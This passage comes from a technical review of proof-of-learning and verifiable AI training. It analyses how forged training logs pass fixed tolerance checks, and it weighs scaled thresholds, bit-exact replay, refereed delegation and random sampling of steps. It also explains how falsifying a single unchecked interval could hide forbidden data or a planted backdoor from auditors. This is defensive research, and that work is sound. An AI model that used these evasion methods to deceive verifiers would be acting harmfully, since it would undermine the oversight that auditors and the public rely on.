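If both moves are shorter than δ/2, the check passes whatever their directions. For moves that short, a fixed threshold gives the verifier no information about whether training took place.

Fang and colleagues showed that this matters in practice. They set δ to 0.8% of the reference distance, which is about 0.57 for ResNet-20 and 0.47 for ResNet-50. Both values are several times the single-step errors of honest training and well inside the range that the original proposal allows. Forged logs for both networks passed, with reproduction errors far below δ. The verifier checked every update, so the result doesn't depend on unchecked steps.

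The forgeries needed no training. Fang and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on a batch. An honest training step takes about three forward passes, so a stretch of 100 steps takes about 300. Forging a stretch of the log took no more computation than one forward pass, however many training steps it was supposed to contain.

A smaller δ wouldn't repair the check, because a forger can always log shorter moves, and the noise in honest training limits how small δ can be. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the ResNet-20 log has 782 stretches, and an allowance of 0.8% for each adds up to more than six times the distance between two unrelated models. To keep the total below that distance, δ would have to be under 0.13%. Single steps of honest training have errors of about 0.1%, so honest stretches of 100 steps would probably fail.

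Zhang and colleagues' 2021 forgery exploited the same weakness, although Fang and colleagues say Zhang's group hadn't identified it. The two groups disagree about how practical the forgery was. Fang and colleagues reproduced it and found that it worked only at the checkpointing intervals Zhang's group had chosen. It also did much worse on the 100-class images than on CIFAR-10, despite extensive tuning.

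Whether the forgery saves computation also depends on the interval, k. The forgery uses an optimisation procedure, and Fang and colleagues estimate that its fastest version takes 43n + 1 forward passes per stretch, where n is the number of rounds of optimisation. Honest training takes about 3k, so the forgery saves computation only if k is more than about 14 times n. At k = 10 it never does, and at k = 100 it does only with six rounds or fewer.

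Fang and colleagues also call the assumptions behind the earlier forgery unrealistic, because the cheater knows δ and can change k. The objection about δ is weak, since their own threat model also lets the cheater know δ. The objection about k is stronger, because a verifier could require short intervals. But the original protocol lists k among the inputs for creating a log, and Jia and colleagues suggest that a prover could save storage by logging once per epoch, which would make k about 390. The later forgeries work without any control over k, so most of this dispute doesn't affect whether a fixed threshold is sound.

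### A threshold that scales with the step

Fang and colleagues' reply to these forgeries is to make the tolerance proportional to the size of the move. The verifier accepts a move if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where α is a constant. If a forger shortens the moves, the tolerance shrinks with them.

They chose this rule because they expect noise in the direction of an update to do more harm to training than noise of the same size elsewhere. An update that points the opposite way would make the network worse at its task. Since training usually succeeds despite the noise, they infer that honest noise rarely changes the direction much. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't give a value for α.

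Lemma 3 makes the connection with direction precise. For any angle θ there is an α such that every accepted pair of moves differs in direction by at most θ. Fang and colleagues prove that such an α exists without giving a formula, but one follows from the law of cosines. Let the shorter move have length a, the longer one length ra with r ≥ 1, and the angle between them be φ. Then

‖g − g′‖² = a² · (1 + r² − 2r · cos φ)

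For a given angle, the right-hand side is smallest when r = 1, where it equals 4a² · sin²(φ/2). An accepted pair has a distance below αa, so sin(φ/2) must be less than α/2. For α up to 2, this gives

φ < 2 · arcsin(α/2)

At α = 1, the value Fang and colleagues tested, the angle can be as large as 60 degrees. At α = 0.1 the limit is about 6 degrees. The rule also limits the longer move to 1 + α times the length of the shorter one.

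On both networks, the verifier with α = 1 rejected Zhang and colleagues' forgery and the newer one that had passed under the fixed threshold. Fang and colleagues also checked that the rule doesn't reject honest training just because its steps are small. A model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs.

They state that the scaled rule is still not provably optimal, because the right limit on the angle also depends on the machine and the software. A limit of 60 degrees is also generous. When two moves of equal length are 60 degrees apart, only half the length of the logged move lies along the other, and its sideways component is 87% of its length. In a space with 270,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to 90 degrees from a given one, so the rule excludes updates chosen blindly but leaves much more freedom to someone who chooses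 the direction.

A smaller α would restrict that freedom, but it could reject honest steps late in training. Some rounding error depends on the size of the weights, so it doesn't shrink when the updates do. Storing checkpoints in a 16-bit format, as Jia and colleagues suggest, makes this worse. A trained ResNet-20 has a weight vector of length about 55, so 16-bit rounding can move it by up to about 0.027. That is negligible beside a fixed δ of 0.57, but under a scaled rule it could exceed the tolerance for a short honest move.

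Nguyen and colleagues' measurements give some idea of how well a scaled threshold works when the verifier sets it from data. In SciCheck, the verifier calculates a relative error by dividing the reproduction error by the distance the recomputed weights moved. To set the threshold, it repeats 50-step segments of its own honest run and multiplies the largest relative error it finds by ten, subject to a small minimum.

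For a small image classifier, the resulting thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. Since the verifier set each threshold at ten times the largest error, those errors ranged from 0.5% to 8.4% of the movement. SciCheck scales by the recomputed move alone, so a threshold of δ limits the angle to arcsin δ, and this limit ranged from about 3 to 57 degrees. The same calibration procedure therefore gave some verifiers a strict check and others a check almost as loose as α = 1.

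Both kinds of mistake occurred with this classifier. About 3% of honest runs failed the replay check despite the tenfold margin. In another run, the prover computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps, and the verifier accepted the segment because its relative error of 0.58 was below that verifier's threshold of 0.65. All honest runs of the other two types of network in the study passed, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the classifier's trouble to GPU routines that don't give exactly the same results each time.

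None of these experiments tested logs forged to pass the scaled rule. Nguyen and colleagues used one fabrication method and left adaptive forgers to future work. The forgeries that Fang and colleagues rejected with α = 1 had been built to pass a fixed threshold.

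## Can the noise be removed instead of modelled?

A verifier needs a tolerance δ only because an honest replay produces weights slightly different from the logged ones. If the replay were bitwise reproducible, meaning that it matched the logged weights to the last bit, the verifier could set δ to zero and reject any difference, and nobody would need a theory of how rounding errors grow.

Exact replay would also shrink the log. A verifier who allows a tolerance needs the weights themselves, because weights that are close but not identical have unrelated hashes. If the replay is exact, the verifier can check the result against a 32-byte hash. Hashes for all 78,200 steps of the ResNet-20 run would take about 2.5 MB, compared with 84 GB for the weights, although the verifier would still need some full checkpoints to start from.

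How hard it is to remove the noise depends on whose machine replays the training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where the same machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different kinds of hardware produce bit-for-bit identical results. Most training libraries have a deterministic mode. That may be enough for a verifier who has the same chips and software as the prover, but a court or an inspector may not have them.

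### Logging how the trainer rounded

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gets different GPUs to produce the same results by computing with more digits than the model needs. The trainer computes each layer in a 64-bit format and rounds the output to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them.

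Rounding alone fails when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers. The trainer's GPU gives 2.4999, which rounds to 2, and the auditor's gives 2.5001, which rounds to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor follows the log and also gets 2.

The auditor can't follow the trainer's direction every time, though. If the trainer gets 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, an auditor who gets 3.0001 and also rounds up ends at 4. So when a value is already very close to its rounded result, the trainer logs "ignore", and both parties round to the nearest number as usual. The procedure is:

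1. The trainer computes a layer in 64 bits, logs "up", "down" or "ignore" for every output value, and rounds the values to 32 bits. The same happens on the backward pass, which computes the gradients.
2. Every few steps the trainer hashes the weights. The hashes go into a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into a single one, called the root.
3. An auditor repeats the whole run on another GPU, correcting the rounding wherever the log requires it, and builds a tree the same way.
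4. If the roots match, the audit ends. If they don't, the two parties search down the tree for the first checkpoint on which they disagree.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor got identical final weights for every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs (the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti). The weights diverged when the auditor rounded without consulting the log.

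The method made the trainer take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The baseline leaves out only the rounding and the disk writes, so these factors may not include the slowdown from 64-bit arithmetic, which Srivastava and colleagues list separately as a limitation.

Storage is the larger overhead. After compression, the rounding log took 18 to 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 MB for ResNet-50, which is about the size of ResNet-50's weights. Over the 100 epochs of the ResNet-50 run, that adds up to more than 7 TB. Srivastava and colleagues report that their GPT-2 log is over 140 times smaller than the original proof-of-learning log, but they assume that the original scheme saves the model at every step. Saving it every 100 steps would reduce the original log to about 28 MB per step, which is close to the size of theirs.

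The auditor uses almost none of the log. In an audit of ResNet-50 training, the auditor needed about 25 corrections per step out of hundreds of millions of logged values, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones an auditor with an unknown GPU will need.

The method also depends on the assumption that two GPUs never differ by more than a certain limit on a single layer. Srivastava and colleagues chose that limit from experiments, and Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object in *Verde* that nothing guarantees GPUs will stay within it. Still, a limit on the difference at one layer is far easier to test than a limit on the error after 100 steps, because the rounding stops errors from accumulating.

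A dishonest trainer could write false directions into the log. If n values lie close to a boundary, choosing a direction for each gives up to 2ⁿ slightly different models, and the trainer can keep the one it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little power, since every one of those models comes from the agreed data and settings. In their measurements, changing the GPU moved the final weights by a distance of about 1.1, while changing the order of the data moved them by 133. But the 1.1 comes from honest rounding, and a trainer who chose directions on purpose might move the weights further. The published correction rule also doesn't test whether a value is near a boundary, so a careful auditor would have to add that test.

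### Settling a dispute with one operation

An auditor who has to repeat the whole run needs nearly as much hardware as the trainer. Arun and colleagues at the company Gensyn want to let a client with very little hardware judge the result. They adapt refereed delegation, an idea from cryptography in which the client gives the same job to two or more trainers and steps in only if their answers differ.

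If two trainers start from the same weights and end with different ones, there must be a first operation at which they part ways. Verde finds it by comparing hashes. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps:

1. Trainers A and B each hash their state every 400 steps. The hashes agree at step 5,200 and differ at step 5,600.
2. Both rerun those 400 steps and hash every 20. They agree at step 5,340 and differ at step 5,360.
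3. Both rerun those 20 steps and hash each one. They agree at step 5,346 and differ at step 5,347.
4. Each sends the referee a list of hashes for the operations inside step 5,347, covering inputs and outputs. The lists first differ at operation 212.
5. Both agree that operation 212 multiplies the pair (3, 5) by the pair (2, 4) and adds the products. A reports 26 and B reports 27. The referee computes 3 · 2 + 5 · 4 = 26 and rejects B's result.

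To settle the dispute, each trainer repeats about 5% of the run and the referee repeats one operation. In a real network that operation may be a large matrix multiplication, but Arun and colleagues estimate that it needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If A and B disagree about an input instead of an output, the referee traces the input back to an earlier operation or checkpoint whose hash both have accepted. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the client's description of the model.

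An honest trainer's result always wins, so the client is guaranteed the right answer if at least one trainer is honest. If they all cheat in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's false result. If they collude on the same false result, there is no dispute, so the referee never steps in.

This suits outsourced training, where the client can pay two companies that are unlikely to collude. It is awkward for inspecting an AI developer, because the second party would need the developer's data and similar hardware.

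Refereed delegation also can't tolerate any noise. If A and B are both honest but their GPUs add the same numbers in a different order, the referee will rule against one of them. So Gensyn wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute many entries at once but adds the terms of each sum in a fixed order.

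The slowdown varies widely with the model and the GPU. Training a Llama language model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model took 126% longer. For large matrix multiplications, the paper's introduction gives a slowdown of under 30%, but its benchmarks show about 35% on one GPU and 60 to 70% on another. This version of RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU at a time, while developers train large models in shorter number formats on thousands of GPUs.

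### From one GPU to a whole training run

Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extended RepOps to a cluster and used it for the complete pretraining of OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They trained it on 400 billion tokens (word fragments) with 48 H100 GPUs, which took 80,957 steps and about 28 days of computing.

To replay a step of this run on one machine, an auditor has to reproduce everything the cluster did in parallel. The data arrive in a fixed sequence that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. The cluster adds up the gradients of the eight GPUs in each machine in a fixed order, then combines the machines' totals in fixed pairs. The auditor computes the 48 shares of the gradient one after another and adds them in the same pattern. Random numbers depend only on a seed and a position, so every chip generates the same ones. Where chips handle numbers differently,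 RepOps makes them all behave like the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps does the same on every chip.

Training was 5.2 times slower than with ordinary PyTorch on the full cluster and 6.8 times slower on a single machine with eight GPUs. Hashing the state at every step added about six seconds per step, which raises the full-cluster slowdown to about 6.7 times. Donaghy and colleagues trained with 8-bit integers to limit the slowdown, and the model ended with a noticeably higher loss than an ordinary 16-bit version trained on the same data.

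Anyone can audit a step, but the whole run is too much for one auditor. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues report, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. They publish a checkpoint every 100 steps, so to audit a step between checkpoints, an auditor must first replay every step since the previous checkpoint.

Determinism on the developer's own hardware adds much less overhead and is already fairly common. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, but says it can reduce the throughput of the attention calculation, a central part of language models, by up to 37.9%. Its scheduling method makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using deterministic routines throughout the training of a frontier model with "minimal performance overhead",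 but gives no figure. The stated aims are debugging and consistency between training and use. An outside audit would also need the data, the checkpoints and matching machines.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested this less demanding kind of exactness for audits of outsourced fine-tuning. The auditor uses the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer, and restores the complete state of the run, including the optimiser's internal values and the state of the random number generator. All 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. On the 7-billion-weight model, deterministic training took 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the texts. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, so they involved much less computation than pretraining.

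A fixed order doesn't solve the problem for chips from different makers. At low precision, AMD and Nvidia hardware round intermediate results differently, so the same additions in the same order can still give different bits. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, avoid this by making the sums exact, since an exact sum is the same in any order. They train in a 4-bit format in which every number is a small integer times a power of two. A sum of products aₖ · bₖ, written in a common unit, involves no rounding if

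Σ |aₖ · bₖ| < 2²⁴

because the 32-bit format used for adding has room for 24 significant binary digits, and no partial sum can then exceed them. (The limit is about 16.8 million, which is why 100,000,000 + 1 lost the 1 in the earlier example.) On a set of educational web pages, 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication results stayed within 24 digits. CertiSum checks the limit while training runs and uses slower, exact routines where the check fails or isn't worth trying.

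With this method, 200 training steps of an 8-billion-weight model gave identical weights on AMD and Nvidia GPUs. With the manufacturers' usual routines, the losses on the two makes of GPU differed from the first step onward, by as much as 13% on the web pages. When Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of AMD GPUs and the division of work among them partway through a run, the results stayed the same.

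| Work | Exact training shown on | Hardware that has to agree | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 million weights, full run; 117 million, fine-tuning | Three types of Nvidia GPU | 20–40%, possibly excluding 64-bit arithmetic |
| Arun and colleagues | Benchmarks up to 8 billion weights | Different GPUs, one at a time | 67–374% at 1 billion weights |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights, full run | Processors, Nvidia and Apple GPUs | 420–580%, before hashing |
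| Xia and colleagues | 7 to 14 billion weights, fine-tuning for 300 steps | Same GPU type and software | 13–50% at 7 billion weights |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | AMD and Nvidia GPUs | 12–61% on larger inputs |

The last column uses a different baseline in each row. CertiSum's overhead is relative to the same 4-bit training without exact sums. On larger inputs, CertiSum was still about as fast as ordinary 16-bit training, or faster.

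*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility of large models a "tractable engineering problem", citing work mostly on inference. The training results also support this view, but none combines a frontier-sized run, different hardware and low overhead. OPEN-1B is the only full pretraining run among them, and Rhyner and colleagues note that its paper reports no replay on a different number of devices. CertiSum has far lower overhead, but they tested it on at most four GPUs at a time. A developer also has to adopt these methods before training starts, because an ordinary run doesn't record the order in which its GPUs added numbers.

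### What an exact match proves

If the replay is exact and the hashes match, the logged step follows from the one before, given the stated data and settings. The short moves in Fang and colleagues' forgeries would no longer pass, because a result that is only close to the correct one is rejected. This still assumes that nobody can find two states with the same hash and that the replay software is correct. A mistake in a shared library would give the same wrong answer on every machine, and RepOps is proprietary.

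Honest provers also lose their margin for error, so one undetected hardware fault during training could make an honest log fail. Hashing during the run helps to find such faults early. The OPEN-1B run stopped and restarted several times, and Donaghy and colleagues checked each restart by comparing hashes for the repeated steps.

Exact replay is less useful for establishing precedence. It would reject the imprecise steps that Jia and colleagues recovered by inversion, but a thief could still pass with a short, valid training run that ends at the stolen weights.

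Removing the noise also doesn't verify steps that nobody replays. Xia and colleagues state that a passed audit shows only that the checked stretches agree with the record. Donaghy and colleagues promise certainty that the model "was trained exactly as declared", but this holds only once honest auditors have checked all 80,957 steps. If each audit checked one step at random, checking them all would take about 960,000 audits on average, roughly twelve times the number of steps in the run.

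Skipping even one step during verification could matter, because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, as Donaghy and colleagues point out. An exact replay of any later step will still match, because that step starts from the altered weights and applies the training rule correctly.

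## Does checking some of the steps vouch for the rest?

Even when replay is exact, replaying every step takes as much computation as training did. The original scheme, like many later ones, therefore has the verifier replay only some steps, so its security depends on what the verifier can infer from them about the rest.

### Checking the largest updates

Under Jia and colleagues' rule, the verifier ranks the intervals between checkpoints in each epoch by how far the weights moved, and replays the top Q. Ranking takes very little computation because it involves no training. Replaying takes E · Q · k training steps, where E is the number of epochs and k is the number of steps between checkpoints. With Q = 5, the verifier would replay 1,000 of the 78,200 steps in the ResNet-20 run if the prover saved a checkpoint at every step, and 10,000 if the prover saved one every ten steps. At k = 100,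 an epoch has only about four intervals, so checking five per epoch would mean replaying the whole run.

The verifier saves much less on data than on computation. Every epoch uses the whole training set, so a small sample of steps from each of 200 epochs ends up touching most of it. If each epoch has s steps, the expected share of the training set that the verifier needs to see is

1 − (1 − Qk/s)ᴱ

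With Q = 5 and k = 1, a verifier who replays about 1.3% of the steps needs about 92% of the pictures. So when a run has many epochs, checking only a sample of the steps does little to keep the prover's data private.

Jia and colleagues had two reasons for choosing to check the largest updates. Updates in honest training tend to be small, because a large step in gradient descent can overshoot. A cheater who wants to save computation has to reach the final weights in fewer steps or jump part of the way, and both tend to produce large updates. The log that Jia and colleagues joined from two unrelated runs is an example.

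The rule doesn't work against a cheating prover who prepares for it. When Fang and colleagues tested it with Q = 5, logs with mostly invalid updates passed. The verifier ranks the updates using checkpoints that the prover logged, so the prover could influence which ones were checked. Checking more updates than the prover expected would have exposed the invalid ones, but then the scheme's security would depend on keeping Q secret.

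### What a representative subset would have to do

Fang and colleagues describe what a better selection rule would need to achieve. Let gᵢ be the i-th update in the log, gᵢ′ the verifier's replay of it, and δᵢ the tolerance for that update. A subset R of the updates is representative if the following holds:

*If ‖gᵢ − gᵢ′‖ > δᵢ for any update in the log, then ‖gⱼ − gⱼ′‖ > δⱼ for at least one update in R.*

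In other words, R contains an invalid update whenever the log does. Their Lemma 4 states that verifying R is equivalent to verifying every update. The proof has two short parts:

- If every update in R passes, the log has no invalid updates, because otherwise R would contain one.
- If an update in R fails, the log has an invalid update, because R is part of the log.

The first part of the lemma restates the definition, and the second would be true of any subset. The lemma is correct, but it contains no information about training. All the difficulty is in Assumption 2, the representativeness assumption. That assumption is useful only if finding and checking a smaller subset of this kind takes less computation in total than replaying the whole log.

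If a log contains exactly one invalid interval, a representative subset must include it, and the prover could have put it anywhere. To be sure of including it without replaying everything, the verifier would need to recognise from the log alone which intervals might be invalid. The size of a move is one clue, but an invalid interval can have a move of ordinary size.

Replaying later steps doesn't help the verifier detect a false earlier step either. Each replay starts from the logged weights, so if a developer changes the weights by hand at step 40,000 and then trains honestly, every interval after the change will replay correctly.

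Fang and colleagues suggest that a representative subset might include updates that are necessary for reaching the final weights, or updates that could not exist if the earlier ones had been wrong. To identify either kind, the verifier would have to compare updates with one another, whereas under the original rule it checks the size of each one separately. Their open questions include how to select the subset and how that selection depends on the optimiser. An honest history might leave a statistical trace in the later weights, but the verifier would need a theory of what honest trajectories look like to use it.

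### Picking steps at random

A verifier that picks intervals at random doesn't need to recognise suspicious steps. The prover commits to the log before the verifier chooses which intervals to replay, so the prover can't arrange the log around the choice. Jia and colleagues also mention random selection, and note that enough random picks would make the verifier confident in the log.

Suppose a fraction f of the intervals is invalid and the verifier checks n of them at random. If a replay always exposes an invalid interval, the probability of finding at least one is

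1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the intervals are invalid, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. The formula allows the verifier to pick the same interval twice, and avoiding repeats improves the odds a little, mainly in short logs. The bound holds however clever the cheater is, and it requires no theory of deep learning beyond a tolerance that separates valid intervals from invalid ones. With such a tolerance, random checks would easily have caught the logs that passed at Q = 5, since most of their steps were invalid.

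The number of checks also doesn't depend on the length of the run. With k = 100, 300 checks require repeating 30,000 training steps, which is 38% of the ResNet-20 run but 0.3% of a run with ten million steps.

Detection is much less likely when very few intervals are false. If one interval in 782 is invalid, 50 checks find it with probability 50/782, or about 6%. Reaching 95% would take 743 checks, which saves little work over replaying the whole run. A different method of random sampling can't improve this, because if every interval is equally likely to be the false one, the chance of finding it equals the share of the log that the verifier replays.

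### How much can one false step do?

A log that passes 300 random checks is probably at least 99% valid. But each training step starts from the result of the one before, so a single false step can invalidate the log as a record of how the final model was trained. In the joined log, every step but one is a real training step, and the false one covers the entire distance between two unrelated models. A small falsified portion can also hide undeclared data from an inspector. In the OPEN-1B run, 100 training steps used about half a billion tokens, so a developer who falsified a single 100-step interval of a similar run could hide training on that much forbidden text.

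A bound on how much of the final model a few steps can determine would close the gap. Random sampling limits how many intervals can be false, so such a bound would also limit the harm they can do.

Distance gives a rough version of such a bound for a thief. Suppose honest training never moves the ResNet-20 weights by more than 1 in an interval, and the verifier rejects any log with a larger move. A thief who has to cover the reference distance of 71 with false steps then needs at least 71 false intervals, about 9% of the log. Fifty random checks would find at least one of them with probability 99%. The size limit catches a single large jump, and the random checks catch a jump spread over many intervals. But the calculation assumes that the thief's valid steps don't bring the weights any closer to the stolen ones, which is another unproven claim about training.

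Distance is less useful for an inspector. A developer who wants to plant a backdoor or train on forbidden data doesn't have to move the weights any fixed distance, and may need to change them only slightly. A small change early in the run can also grow. But ordinary numerical noise can push a faithful replay of the whole ResNet-20 run about 95% of the reference distance away from the original, so a large difference in the final weights isn't a sign of harm. The bound would have to concern the model's behaviour and cover changes made near the end of the run, when little training remains that might undo them.

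### A sampling scheme that states its assumption

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies random sampling to a related problem, in which a client queries a company's server and wants to know whether the answer came from the promised model. The paper also states the statistical property that the sampling depends on. The scheme assumes that someone published a correct commitment to the finished weights, and it does not check how they were trained.

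A neural network computes its answer in layers of small units, called neurons. Each neuron j produces a number, its activation, from the activations of the neurons that feed into it:

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · aᵢ)

Here the wᵢⱼ are weights and φ is a fixed function. The list of all the activations is the execution trace, which has the same role here as the log of checkpoints in PoL. The check works as follows:

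1. The server sends its answer and commits to the trace.
2. The client sends a random challenge, which fixes a path through the network. The path starts at one output neuron, continues to a random neuron among those feeding into it, and so on back to the input.
3. The server reveals the activations and weights needed to check that path, and the client recomputes each activation on it.

The researchers chose paths because checking single neurons at random worked badly. Two models often compute nearly the same thing in their early layers and differ only in the late ones, so a check in an early layer is likely to pass even if the answer is wrong.

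Sampling makes the scheme fast. For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof with an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds.

The security argument relies on trace separation. For an honest model, a substitute model and a query drawn from stated distributions, this means that if the two models' outputs differ by at least a set amount, their traces also differ by at least a set amount, except with probability ε₁. Suppose this holds and the path test accepts a trace that far from the honest one with probability at most ε₂. Then, by Theorem 1, a server running the substitute model gets a sufficiently wrong answer accepted with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂, because it succeeds only if the traces are close or the test misses the difference.

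The theorem is proved, but it depends on two conditions that have only been measured. Anchuri and colleagues compared two image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They ran 50 random paths on each of 3,522 dog pictures, and the average difference along a path was never below 0.070. They also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 pieces of text, and the average difference rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. They acknowledge that no theorem establishes trace separation and that a security proof would need one.

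These measurements support trace separation better than they support the path test. They compare the substitute's activations with the honest model's, which the client never sees. The client can only check whether each revealed activation follows from the revealed activations that feed into it. Because the two models' weights differ, an honest trace of the substitute should usually fail this check too. But the published differences don't directly measure how often it fails.

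Theorem 1 also covers only a server that runs another model and submits that model's real trace. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging a trace, and none succeeded under a strict tolerance. But on a tiny three-layer network, one method that never passed at every layer with a tolerance of 0.0001 passed about 73% of the time with a tolerance of 0.1. They describe security against arbitrary cheaters as an open problem for language models.

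One obstacle is that random paths, like random checks of a training log, are likely to miss a small change. If a cheater alters a single neuron in a layer of N, a random path finds it with probability at most 1/N. Llama-2-7B has layers with 4,096 neurons, so one path would catch such a change at most 0.024% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would take at least 12,000 independent paths.

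Trace separation for training would mean that two procedures producing sufficiently different models must disagree at many steps. This may well hold for a contractor who uses the wrong data or skips work throughout the run, in which case a few random checks would be enough. It does not hold for arbitrary cheaters, since the joined log is a counterexample.

Anchuri and colleagues argue that a low chance of detection can still be useful when a company answers many queries, because one that regularly substitutes a cheaper model will eventually be caught. Penalties can also deter cheating. In the example with one false interval and 50 checks, cheating stops being profitable once the penalty exceeds about 15 times the gain. But a developer who falsifies one interval of one training run takes the risk once, and the verifier can raise the chance of detection only by replaying more of the log.

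## Is it cheaper to invent a training run once the final weights are known?

Even an exact replay of every step doesn't prove who trained the model first, because a thief might find a valid run that reaches the stolen weights with less computation than the original training. To rule this out, proof-of-learning assumes that knowing the final weights in advance saves no work.

### What counts as a cheap forgery

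Fang and colleagues treat honest training as a probability distribution over all the valid logs that end at the final weights W_T. A cost function C gives each log a positive number, such as the number of gradients in it. An algorithm is c-cheap, for some c below 1, if it takes the training data and W_T, returns a valid log, and satisfies

E[C(its log)] ≤ c · E[C(honest log ending at W_T)]

With c = 0.1, a c-cheap algorithm would let a thief produce logs with a tenth of the computation that honest training takes. The cheapness assumption is that no c-cheap algorithm exists.

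The cost function measures the log, but a thief cares about the work needed to produce it. Under this definition, a forgery with a short log would have a low cost even if finding that log took as much computation as a hundred training runs. A useful assumption has to count all the forger's computation, including failed attempts.

The assumption also fails trivially because it covers every algorithm, including a program that already contains a complete valid log ending at W_T and prints it. If C measured work, printing the log would take almost none. If C measures the log, the program can contain the valid log with the lowest C, which is below the honest average unless all honest logs have the same C. Such a program exists whether or not anyone knows how to write it. So the assumption is false for a fixed data set and model, however hard forgery may be in practice.

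Cryptographers have the same problem with hash functions. A fixed hash function with more inputs than outputs must give some two inputs the same output, so a program that prints such a pair exists even if nobody can find it. The usual remedy is to draw the function at random from a large family after fixing the attacker's program, which then can't contain the answer. A sound cheapness assumption would use the same order:

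1. Fix the forging algorithm, its length and its computing budget.
2. Train a model honestly from fresh random weights, with a fresh order of batches, and call the result W_T.
3. Give the algorithm the training data and W_T.
4. Count a success if it returns a valid log within its budget.

The assumption would then be that every algorithm with a budget below the computation needed for training succeeds with at most some small probability. The limit on the algorithm's length matters because a long enough program could contain a log for every possible W_T. The budget should also cover any work the forger does before step 2, since a thief might prepare once and forge logs for many stolen models. This version also covers algorithms that succeed only some of the time, which the original definition leaves out.

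### Two conditions a cheap algorithm must meet

Fang and colleagues derive two properties that a c-cheap algorithm would need, which they call stability and query complexity. They don't prove that such algorithms are impossible.

Suppose honest logs have an average cost of E, with variance σ², and a c-cheap algorithm's logs cost cE on average. The two averages are E(1 − c) apart. Lemma 5 uses this gap to limit how often the two kinds of log can have similar costs. An honest log whose cost is within a of cE must lie at least E(1 − c) − a below its own average. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity strays far from its average, then gives

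P ≤ σ² / (E(1 − c) − a)²

as long as a is smaller than E(1 − c).

The paper prints a plus sign in front of the a where there should be a minus, which makes the bound too strong. Suppose 10% of honest logs take 70 units of compute and the rest take about 103.3, so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. With c = 0.5 and a = 20, the 10% of logs that take 70 units are within 20 of the c-cheap algorithm's average of 50. The corrected bound allows up to 11% of honest logs in that range, but the printed bound allows only 2%, so it is false in this case. Correcting the sign weakens the lemma most when a is large, and the lemma gives no limit once a reaches E(1 − c). The two versions agree at a = 0, so the lemma still shows that honest training rarely produces logs that take as little compute as a c-cheap algorithm's.

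Lemma 6 concerns a forger who keeps drawing honest logs until one is cheap enough. Its wording doesn't quite match its proof, which gives a minimum number of attempts. Setting a = 0, the chance that one honest log costs cE or less is at most

p = σ² / (E(1 − c))²

and n independent attempts succeed with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the standard deviation is 10% of the average cost and c = 0.5, then p is 4%, and the forger needs at least 27 attempts to succeed with probability 2/3. If the forger wants to save only 10%, so that c = 0.9, then p is 1 and the lemma gives no useful minimum.

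The figure of 27 is low because Chebyshev's inequality allows for every possible distribution of the computation used in honest runs. If that distribution were a bell curve, a log that took half the average computation would be five standard deviations below the mean, and the forger would need almost four million attempts. In many practical cases, no number of attempts would be enough, because engineers usually fix the number of epochs in advance, as in the 200-epoch runs on ResNet-20. Every honest log then contains the same number of steps, so none takes much less computation than the others.

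The forger also has no way to make these attempts. Lemma 6 assumes that the forger can draw from the distribution of honest logs that end at W_T, but a fresh training run ends at different weights. Neither lemma rules out an algorithm that uses W_T to look for a log directly. Something that is hard to find by random sampling may still be easy to find by a better method. For example, nobody could find the square root of a 100-digit square number by picking 50-digit numbers at random, but a computer can calculate it in an instant.

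Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their two conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient, and they leave the existence of c-cheap algorithms as an open problem. Proving that no algorithm can meet the conditions would settle the question in favour of PoL. Finding one that does would be inconclusive, because it might still fail to produce valid logs.

### How far apart do independent runs end?

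Fang and colleagues wanted to see whether someone could reach the stolen weights by ordinary training. For each network, they used 30 pairs of models to measure the reference distance, which is the distance between two independent runs of the same recipe.

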